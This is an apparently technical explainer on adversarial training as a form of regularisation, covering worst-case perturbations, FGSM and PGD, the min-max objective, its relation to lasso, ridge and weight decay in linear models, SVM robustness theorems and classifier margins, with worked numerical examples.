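# Training against loss-maximising perturbations as regularisation: margins, robustness and generalisation

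## What is a worst-case perturbation, and how does one train against it?

A worst-case perturbation is the change to a model's input, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the model's error. Adversarial training finds such changes during training and trains the model on the altered inputs. It is best known for its use in security, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Gonçalves et al. (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, call adversarial training the most widely used strategy for making models more robust. Because it can also improve or worsen a model's performance on unaltered data, it can be seen as a kind of regularisation, a group of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

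### Loss, overfitting and weight decay

A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights θ. An image classifier takes an input x, a long list of pixel values, and gives a probability for each possible label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists the slope of the loss in each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train, repeatedly computes this gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the slope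 of the loss in each pixel and is used to find worst-case perturbations.

A training set is finite, so the loss on it only estimates how the model will do on new examples. An overfitted model has a low error on its training examples and a much higher one on new examples. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes regularisation as managing this gap by adding information, often through an extra term in the loss. This information can be quite vague, such as a belief that nearby inputs should get similar outputs.

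Weight decay is the most familiar example. One form adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖₂² to the loss, where ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The other form, which gave the method its name, shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction at every training step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that the two forms produce identical steps under plain stochastic gradient descent if λ equals the shrinkage rate divided by the learning rate. They differ under Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step by the past size of its gradients, because the penalty then acts too weakly on weights with large gradients. Large networks now usually use the shrinking form, according to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026). In both forms, the pressure on a given set of weights does not depend on the training inputs, which is the main difference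 from the methods below.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack has altered them, and it means little without stating the attack and its radius, the size limit on the perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports both for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A normally trained network had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but an accuracy of only 6.4% under a simple attack that could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was 98.8%, and robust accuracy at the same radius was 93.2% against a 40-step attack and 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 random starting points. A measured robust accuracy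 is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same group found that clean accuracy fell from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255.

### From a blind spot to a training objective

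In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They then mixed the altered examples into the training set of a small digit classifier, replacing them continually as the network changed. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone. The search used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and was too slow for larger experiments.

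Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome (a wrong label) and minimised the size of the change. Most later work fixes the size and maximises the damage. With r for the perturbation and ε for its radius, the training problem is

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that setting ε to zero removes the attack and gives back standard training. Mądry and colleagues based their account on this min-max form and traced it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, had already derived adversarial training from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that stay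 good when the data shift within a known range.

The formula keeps the label y fixed while x moves, which assumes that no allowed change alters the right answer. This assumption limits how large the radius can be. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell them apart. Within a sensible radius, a small enough inner maximum for an example guarantees that no allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify it.

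In practice, training alternates between the two problems. Shaham and colleagues' algorithm holds the weights fixed and takes one uphill step from each example in the batch, then holds the perturbed examples fixed and takes one downhill step in the weights. The second step ignores the fact that the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth losses and exact maximisers. It implies that a small enough step against the gradient at the maximiser, with r treated as a constant, reduces the inner maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they have kinks and the maximisers are approximate, but Mądry and colleagues relied on it anyway and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

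### The first-order solution

Finding the exact worst perturbation of a deep network is intractable in general. For a small radius, though, the loss is close to a linear function of r:

L(θ, x + r, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·r,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and g·r is the sum of the products of their entries. The only thing left to maximise is g·r, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

The answer depends on how one measures size. The L2 norm of a vector is its ordinary length, the max norm is its largest entry in absolute value, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Every norm has a dual norm, defined as the largest value that g·u can take when u has size at most 1. It follows at once that a perturbation of size ε can raise the linearised loss by at most ε times the dual norm of g. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of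 Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove the general formula for the best r by Hölder's inequality, but the common cases need less machinery:

- Under an L2 limit, g·r is largest when r points the same way as g. So r = ε g/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. The L2 norm is its own dual.
- Under a max-norm limit, each entry of r can move by ε independently of the others, so each should move in whichever direction raises the loss. So r = ε sign(g), where sign replaces each entry by +1, −1 or 0, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁. The dual of the max norm is the L1 norm.
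- Under an L1 limit, the entries share one budget, and the best use of it is to spend everything on the steepest entry. The loss rises by ε times the max norm of g.

Suppose the loss has gradient (3, −4) with respect to an input with two entries, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. The L2 perturbation that most increases the linearised loss is (0.06, −0.08), which raises it by 0.5. The corresponding max-norm perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which raises it by 0.7, and the L1 perturbation is (0, −0.1), which raises it by 0.4.

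*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the max-norm solution as the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation, which made adversarial training practical. The method also supported the paper's explanation of why the attacks work. If g has n entries of average size m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method produced error rates of 99.9% in a plain linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units).

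Substituting the loss-maximising r into the linearised loss gives L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖∗, where ‖g‖∗ is the dual norm of the gradient g. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) concluded in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* that training on first-order perturbations is approximately training with a gradient penalty, which penalises how steeply the loss rises around each training input. Unlike weight decay, this penalty depends on the data.

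### Projected gradient ascent

The linear approximation is good only near x. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger radii, networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations. These networks did badly on clean images and had no resistance to stronger attacks.

The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent or PGD because it descends on the negative loss, works as follows under a max-norm limit:

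1. Start from a random point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, and move every entry by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the allowed region: clip any entry that has moved more than ε from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Under an L2 limit, step 2 moves a distance α along the gradient, and step 3 shrinks the total perturbation back to length ε if it is longer than that. For CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The steps total 14, so the search can reach the edge of the region and still have steps left to move along it.

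Such a search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, and the evidence that it comes close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many widely separated points, but with very similar loss values and no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. An isolated perturbation with much higher loss could still exist where gradient-based searches don't reach it.

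Searching for worst-case perturbations with a single-step method such as Shaham and colleagues' roughly doubles training time, and a 7-step search requires about eight gradient computations for every weight update. Researchers are still trying to eliminate the search. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), for instance, replaces it with a penalty on the model's response along a fixed set of directions.

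### Choices that separate the methods

The method described so far perturbs the input to raise the loss on the true label, then trains on the perturbed input. Each of these parts can be varied.

The perturbation can be applied to the input, the hidden layers or the weights. Szegedy and colleagues got their lower test error only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer. Goodfellow and colleagues usually did better by perturbing the input, because a network whose hidden activations have no upper limit can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters. Words can't be altered slightly, so the usual approach for language models is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this approach. For a simplified model, it derives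 a bound on the error under attacks on the input itself, and the bound falls as the radius in embedding space grows. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), perturbs the weights. It applies the same dual-norm solution to the gradient with respect to the weights, within a radius ρ, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the perturbed ones.

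Virtual adversarial training (VAT), the method of Miyato and colleagues, uses the perturbation that most changes the model's own current prediction, instead of the one that most increases the loss. Finding this perturbation requires no label, so VAT can also use unlabelled data.

Shaham and colleagues trained only on perturbed examples, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean and the perturbed loss. Other methods replace the explicit min-max problem with a penalty on the model's sensitivity. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), such penalties usually take less computation than adversarial training but can protect less well against targeted attacks.

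All of these methods fix a radius in advance and penalise the loss inside it. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue in *MMA Training* that the choice of radius is largely arbitrary and that one value is unlikely to suit every example, since some images are more ambiguous than others. For a correctly classified input, the margin is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction becomes wrong. Their method trains the model to increase this margin up to a cap, which in effect gives each example its own radius.

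## In a linear model, how does this differ from weight decay?

In a linear model, the worst-case perturbation has an exact formula, so adversarial training can be compared directly with weight decay. The model's score is w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each entry of the input x and b is a constant. A perturbation r of size ε changes this score by w·r, and so by at most ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights (L1 under a max-norm limit, L2 under an L2 limit).

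Adversarial training of a linear model always penalises a norm of the weights, as weight decay does. Weight decay adds the norm to the loss, whereas adversarial training puts it inside the loss function, next to the model's error on each example. The strength of the adversarial penalty therefore depends on how well the model fits the data.

### A penalty inside the loss

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, here y = +1 and y = −1. It predicts the class that matches the sign of the score w·x + b. Its cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The product y(w·x + b), the score for the correct label, is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as this product grows.

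The worst perturbation is the one that lowers the correct-label score most. Under a max-norm limit this is r = −εy sign(w), which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial logistic regression therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

while logistic regression with L1 weight decay of strength λ minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the adversarial version, but their printed formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = +1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for any convex loss that never rises as the correct-label score grows, the worst perturbation of size ε subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from that score.

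The worst perturbation depends on the example only through its label, so a single pattern, the signs of the weights, can defeat the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Adding this pattern, scaled by ε = 0.25, to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### When the penalty fades and when it grows

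A linear model with weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5), with label y = +1, a clean score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. With a max-norm radius of 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2), which moves the input to (0.8, 0.7) and lowers the score by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to 0.9. The loss rises by 0.140, to 0.341.

Multiplying the weights by 4 makes the classifier more confident without moving its boundary. The clean score is now 6 and the perturbed score 3.6, so the perturbation adds only 0.024 to the loss. An L1 penalty would quadruple, because ‖w‖₁ rises from 3 to 12.

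If the same input has the label −1 instead, the model is wrong and the added loss grows:

| Label | Weights | ‖w‖₁ | Clean loss | Loss after the worst perturbation | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (correctly classified) | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.201 | 0.341 | 0.140 |
| +1 (correctly classified) | (8, −4) | 12 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| −1 (misclassified) | (2, −1) | 3 | 1.701 | 2.216 | 0.514 |
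| −1 (misclassified) | (8, −4) | 12 | 6.002 | 8.400 | 2.398 |

Each figure is rounded separately. In the last row the added loss is almost exactly ε‖w‖₁ = 2.4, which is what an L1 penalty of strength 0.2 would add.

In general, the adversarial loss rises with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the perturbed input. For the correctly classified example, this probability is 0.289 with the original weights and 0.027 with the larger ones. Adversarial training on that example therefore acts like L1 weight decay with a strength of 0.058 at the original weights and 0.005 at the larger ones. On a badly misclassified example, the probability is close to 1, so the strength is close to its maximum of 0.2.

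Which of these happens as the weights grow depends on the margin, the distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary. In the max norm, the margin is the correct-label score divided by ‖w‖₁, which is 1.5/3 = 0.5 in the example above. The score after the worst perturbation is ‖w‖₁ × (margin − ε). Scaling up the weights therefore lowers the adversarial loss towards zero if the margin exceeds the radius ε, but raises it if the margin is smaller than ε, even though the model classifies the clean input correctly. With ε = 0.6, the adversarial loss is 0.854 for the original weights and 1.463 for weights four times as large.

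Goodfellow and colleagues drew two conclusions from this. They called L1 weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training, because weight decay still applies when the margin is already good, while the adversarial penalty can disappear once the model's predictions are confident enough. They also concluded that adversarial training makes underfitting worse, because a model too simple to fit its data leaves many examples misclassified or close to the boundary, where the penalty stays near full strength.

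### Weight decay and adversarial training on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that L1 weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do, and that the overestimate grows with model complexity. In a classifier with ten classes, an L1 penalty on all ten weight vectors counts the worst perturbation for each output separately, but one perturbation usually can't align with all ten vectors at once. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network with many hidden units. A usable weight-decay coefficient should therefore be much smaller than the perturbation radius that suits adversarial training.

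Their MNIST experiment fits this argument, though it used maxout networks, which are deep rather than linear. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was already too strong, and training got stuck with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the networks to train but did not improve generalisation.

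The factor of 100 doesn't measure relative strength, because the coefficient multiplies the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights, while ε limits the change to each pixel. The failure at 0.0025 shows only that one can't reuse the value of ε as the weight decay coefficient. The finding that no smaller coefficient helped is more informative, but Goodfellow and colleagues reported it in a single sentence without error rates. It also covers only L1 decay on one layer of one kind of network, so it doesn't show how well the more common L2 decay would have done.

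### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y as w·x and minimises the average squared residual, where the residual is y − w·x. The two standard ways to add weight decay are ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to this loss, and the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ and tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

A perturbation of size ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖∗ in either direction, and the worst one moves it away from y. Ribeiro and colleagues used this to eliminate the inner maximisation. Adversarially trained linear regression minimises the average of

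(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)².

(They write δ for the radius and β for the weights.) Expanding the square and averaging over the training set gives three terms:

mean squared residual + 2ε‖w‖∗ × (mean absolute residual) + ε²‖w‖∗².

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, point out that the last term is negligible for a small radius. Under a max-norm limit, the remaining terms resemble the lasso, except that the strength of the L1 penalty is proportional to the mean absolute residual, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves, much as it does in logistic regression. But even a model that fits every training example perfectly has an adversarial loss of ε²‖w‖∗², because squared error has no flat region where a perturbation would do no harm.

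#### Very small and very large radii

When a model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors usually fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression approaches the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm as λ goes to zero, but any positive λ gives a different solution. Adversarial training behaves differently. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, if the training inputs are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm is a solution of adversarial training for every radius up to a threshold, and for no radius above it. The threshold is

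ε̄ = 1/(n‖α‖∞),

where n is the number of training examples and α is the vector with one entry per example that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Here X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y is the vector of outputs, and ‖·‖ is the norm that limits the perturbations.

A case with one training example shows why there is a threshold. Let the input have length 1 and the output be 1, and limit the perturbation to L2 norm ε. The best weight vector points along the input, so write w = ax for some number a. The adversarial loss is the square of |1 − a| + ε|a|. Between a = 0 and a = 1, the expression inside the square is a straight line with slope ε − 1, so the minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1 and at a = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression on the same example gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as λ grows.

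With more examples the jump need not go all the way to zero, but it is still abrupt. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated regression with 60 training examples and 200 random features. The training error of adversarial training dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted threshold as they shrank the radius, while the training errors of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually. A model trained with a radius below the threshold can therefore still fit noise in its training data, and the radius only determines which of the perfect fits it reaches.

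The all-zero weight vector is a solution if and only if the radius is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. Under a max-norm limit, the numerator is the largest absolute value among the sums obtained by multiplying each feature by the outputs and adding over the examples. The lasso also sets every weight to zero at a finite regularisation strength, but ridge regression normally never does.

#### When it matches the lasso and ridge regression

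Between these extremes, Ribeiro and colleagues found conditions under which adversarial training gives exactly the same solutions as weight decay. Every output must be non-negative, every feature must average to zero over the training set, and the fitted weights must be small, with ‖w‖∗ no larger than the smallest value of |y|/‖x‖ over the training examples.

The expanded objective shows why these conditions are enough. If the weights are that small, no prediction exceeds its output, so every residual is non-negative and equals its absolute value. Because the features average to zero, the predictions do too, so the mean absolute residual equals the mean output. The penalty depended on the fit only through this mean, which is now constant. The objective is then the mean squared residual plus an increasing function of ‖w‖∗. Its minimiser is a lasso solution under a max-norm limit and a ridge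 solution under an L2 limit, for some λ that has no closed formula in terms of the radius. When the outputs can be negative or the weights are larger, the match is only approximate, and it requires the features to be distributed symmetrically around zero.

Adversarial training can closely match the lasso and ridge regression, as the Diabetes dataset shows. The dataset has 442 patients, and the task is to predict disease progression from ten variables, including age, body mass index and blood pressure. Ribeiro and colleagues traced the ten fitted coefficients as the strength of each method varied. The paths for max-norm adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set some coefficients to exactly zero. The paths for L2 adversarial training and ridge regression were also very similar, except that the adversarial coefficients all reached zero at a finite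 radius. A linear model with only ten variables cannot fit all 442 patients exactly, so this example does not show the jump to interpolation.

#### Choosing the strength

To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso needs a λ proportional to the size of the noise in the outputs, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the residuals contain the noise and scale the penalty, so the penalty adjusts to the noise automatically. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that a max-norm radius proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of features, gives the same error bound as a lasso tuned with knowledge of the noise. This radius does not depend on the noise level. They also noted that, when the noise is Gaussian and n is large enough, this radius is above the interpolation threshold, so the guarantee does not cover models that fit the noise exactly.

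In a test on wheat data, where the task was to predict one of a plant's traits from its genes, adversarial training with an untuned radius computed from randomly generated noise did about as well as a lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation. With 1,000 genetic features, the tuned lasso and tuned max-norm adversarial training both had clearly lower test error than the interpolator with the smallest L1 norm. As the number of features grew, the three methods' test errors became about equal.

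Ribeiro and colleagues' bound shrinks like 1/√n. Xie and Huo proved a faster rate for problems in which only s of the p true weights are non-zero. If the features are not too strongly correlated, the prediction error of max-norm adversarial training is of order s log p / n. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, and the lasso was already known to achieve it. In this setting, adversarial training therefore matches the best weight penalty, and its only theoretical advantage is that its strength is easier to choose.

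#### A ridge penalty that adjusts during training

These results describe the weights that minimise the objective. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed how stochastic gradient descent gets there, for L2 adversarial training of linear regression on Gaussian data with many features. On average, each step is a step of ridge regression with its own learning rate and its own penalty strength. Let q be the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂, divided by the root-mean-square residual. The strength at that moment is

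λ = (ε² + cε/q) / (1 + cεq), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

The constant c appears because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is 0.80 times its standard deviation. With ε = 0.1, the ridge strength is about 0.80 when the residuals are ten times as large as the weight vector. It falls to 0.083 when the two are equal and to 0.010 when the weight vector is ten times as large as the residuals. So the pull towards zero weakens as the fit improves.

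If q settles during training, the final weights are a ridge solution with the λ that corresponds to the final q. They therefore keep a fraction v/(v + λ) of the true weight along an independent direction in which the inputs have variance v, so weights shrink strongly along low-variance directions and very little along high-variance ones. In this model, a well-chosen ridge penalty can reach any predictor that L2 adversarial training reaches. The difference is that in adversarial training, the radius and the data together determine the regularisation strength.

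*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) solves adversarial regression as a sequence of weighted ridge regressions. After each one, the algorithm recalculates the weight on every training example and every parameter.

### Support vector machines and the shared budget

A much-cited theorem proves that robustness to perturbations is exactly equivalent to weight decay, but for a different kind of perturbation from the one used in adversarial training.

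It applies to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). This loss is zero once the correct-label score reaches 1, and below that it rises in a straight line. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered m training examples with perturbations r₁, …, rₘ whose sizes add up to at most c. They proved that minimising the worst-case total hinge loss over all such perturbations is equivalent to minimising

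c‖w‖∗ + the total hinge loss on the clean examples.

The proof starts from the fact that moving an example by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖∗, so perturbations that share a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖∗. Some perturbation achieves this maximum if no linear classifier separates the training data, because every choice of w and b then misclassifies at least one example. A misclassified example lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so using the whole budget on it can add exactly c‖w‖∗.

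The equivalence depends on each of these conditions:

- The loss is the hinge loss, whose slope has the same steepness for every example that is on the wrong side.
- The training data are not linearly separable. On separable data, c‖w‖∗ is only an upper bound on the damage, because a classifier may have every example so far from the boundary that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss.
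- The penalty is the norm itself. Most support vector machines use the squared norm instead, but this gives the same family of solutions with a different coefficient.
- All the examples share one budget.

The shared budget matters most in a comparison with adversarial training, which gives each example its own full radius. In the earlier example, with w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.2, a correctly classified input with a score of 1.5 has a hinge loss of zero. The worst perturbation lowers the score to 0.9 and adds a loss of 0.1. If the label is −1 instead, the worst perturbation adds the full ε‖w‖∗ = 0.6. Adversarial training with the hinge loss thus adds ε‖w‖∗ for each example that already has a positive loss, less for examples whose loss is zero until they are perturbed, and nothing for examples whose loss stays at zero. The total depends on how many examples are in each group, whereas the weight-decay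 term c‖w‖∗ does not.

Giving each of the m examples the whole budget c can also raise the penalty's coefficient on ‖w‖∗ from c to as much as mc, as Xu and colleagues point out. They consider this far too conservative because it guards against a worst-case shift of every example at once, while real noise rarely pushes all examples in harmful directions together. They cite earlier work in which an ordinary norm penalty often did better than per-example robust training when the disturbance was neutral noise.

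They also used the theorem to explain why weight decay helps on new data. A test example within a distance c of a training example with the same label can be treated as a perturbed copy of it. As the training and test sets grow, almost every test example can be paired with its own training example in this way, and the robust objective then bounds the test loss. This gave them a new proof that support vector machines approach the best achievable error as the data grow. The proof treats weight decay as protection against perturbations, but these again have a shared budget.

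#### A family that joins the two kinds of budget

For regression, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect shared and separate budgets in one formula. Their method gives example i its own radius tᵢ, and chooses these radii to do the most damage subject to a limit on their average p-th power:

(t₁ᵖ + … + tₙᵖ)/n ≤ εᵖ.

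When p is infinite, the limit applies to the largest radius, every example gets the full ε, and the method is adversarial training. When p is 2, the examples share a budget, and the most damaging choice makes each radius proportional to the size of that example's residual. The worst-case loss then simplifies to

(root-mean-square residual + ε‖w‖∗)².

Under a max-norm limit, minimising this is the same as minimising the root-mean-square residual plus ε‖w‖₁, a method known as the square-root lasso. Its penalty is outside the loss and has a fixed strength, as in weight decay. The family does not extend below p = 2, because the limit would then allow a tiny fraction of the data to move so far that the worst-case squared error became infinite.

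The difference between separate and shared budgets matters less for regression than for support vector machines. Stefansson and colleagues proved that, as in adversarial training, a good radius does not depend on the noise level for any member of the family from p = 2 to infinity. Their upper bounds on the prediction error also shrink at the same rate for every p, and simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity followed these rates. Because these are only upper bounds, the choice of p could still matter on some datasets. One difference is that the interpolation threshold is the same for every p above 2 but typically higher for the square-root lasso.

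### Which weight norm to combine with adversarial training

Since the penalty inside the loss fades for confident predictions, one can add ordinary weight decay outside it. For classification, this raises the question of which norm to use. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers trained on

the sum of the worst-case losses + λ × (the sum of |wⱼ| to the power r),

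where r = 1 gives L1 weight decay and r = 2 gives L2 weight decay. They analysed Gaussian inputs in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of features d both grow with a fixed ratio n/d. In this limit the test errors converge to values that one can calculate without training a model. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the calculations.

A general upper bound on the gap between robust error on the training set and robust error on new data has two terms, one of which doesn't involve the perturbations. The other is proportional to the radius and to the largest dual norm the weights can have, and it shrinks like 1/√n. This suggests that a penalty that directly limits the dual norm, which is L1 for max-norm attacks, will help most when the radius is large and the data are scarce.

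The exact calculations confirmed this. With max-norm attacks and the best λ for each norm, L1 weight decay gave a lower robust error than L2 when the attack radius was large and there were few examples per feature. With one example per feature, the best power r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the radius grew. With no perturbation, L2 was the natural choice for these data.

Vilucchio and colleagues also split the robust error into the clean error and the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. The advantage of L1 with scarce data came from the second part, which approached zero only for L1 as the number of examples per feature shrank. L1 therefore mainly improved resistance to attack, and the result is not evidence that combining L1 weight decay with adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary data. Their comparison uses the best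 λ for each norm, which someone with a small dataset would have to estimate.

The same principle holds when an attack can move inputs further in some directions than in others. The best penalty in their calculations was again the dual of the attack's norm, which penalises weights most in the directions where the attack can move inputs furthest. Its advantage over other penalties grew with the attack's radius.

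Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, kept L2 weight decay outside the loss and varied the shape of the perturbations used in training. When all the features were of one type, every form of adversarial training performed the same once data were plentiful. This is expected if the inner penalty treats all directions alike, because it then shrinks all the weights in proportion, and rescaling the weights of a linear classifier with no constant term does not change its predictions. When some features were more informative or easier to attack than others, the shape of the training perturbations did matter. Some directions could then be defended without any loss of accuracy, while defending others reduced it. Protecting all features uniformly was an effective defence in their model. A single L2 weight-decay term can't distinguish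 between features by itself, since it penalises a weight on a fragile feature as much as an equal weight on a robust one.

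## Does worst-case training produce larger margins?

Adversarial training usually produces larger margins in the norm of the attack, but it can shrink them in another norm. The answer also depends on whether one measures the smallest margin or the average margin across the training examples. Any increase needs to be compared with ordinary gradient descent, which already tends towards a large-margin classifier when the training data are linearly separable.

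### Measuring a margin

In a linear classifier, the max-norm margin is the correct-label score divided by ‖w‖₁, and the L2 margin is the same score divided by ‖w‖₂. Both margins are negative for a misclassified input, and their absolute values are its distances to the decision boundary in the two norms.

The minimum margin is the smallest margin in a dataset, and the average margin is the mean. A support vector machine that separates its training data perfectly maximises the minimum margin.

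An example from Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1. The classifiers have no constant b, so a point with label −1 would be equivalent to its mirror image through the origin with label +1. The table compares three weight vectors of length 1:

| Weights | Minimum L2 margin | Average L2 margin | Minimum max-norm margin | Lowest score after a max-norm perturbation of 1/4 |
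|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3)/5 | 0.550 | **0.625** | 0.393 | 0.200 |
| (2, 1)/√5 | **0.559** | 0.615 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** | **0.250** |

The best value in each column is in bold, and no classifier of this kind does better. So each of the three measures, the average L2 margin, the minimum L2 margin and the minimum max-norm margin, is largest for a different classifier.

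These are input margins, which measure distances between inputs. An output margin is the difference between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score. It is easy to compute for any network, but multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes the output margin ten times larger without moving the boundary. A large distance between classes in a hidden layer doesn't guarantee a large input margin either, because the earlier layers stretch some distances and shrink others.

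Computing the input margin of a deep network exactly is NP-hard, so researchers estimate it in one of three ways:

- Linearise the network around the input. The estimated distance to the boundary between two classes is then the difference between their scores, divided by the dual norm of that difference's gradient. If the scores differ by 2 and the gradient is (3, −4), the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4 in L2 and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 in the max norm.
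- Run an attack and measure the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The true margin can be smaller than this but not larger.
- Bound how fast the scores can change near the input, and divide the score difference by that rate. This gives a lower bound if the rate is right.

### Gradient descent without perturbations

Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro proved in 2018 that gradient descent with a small constant step size converges to the maximum-margin direction on almost any linearly separable two-class dataset. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, state the theorem for smooth, decreasing losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the support vector machine.

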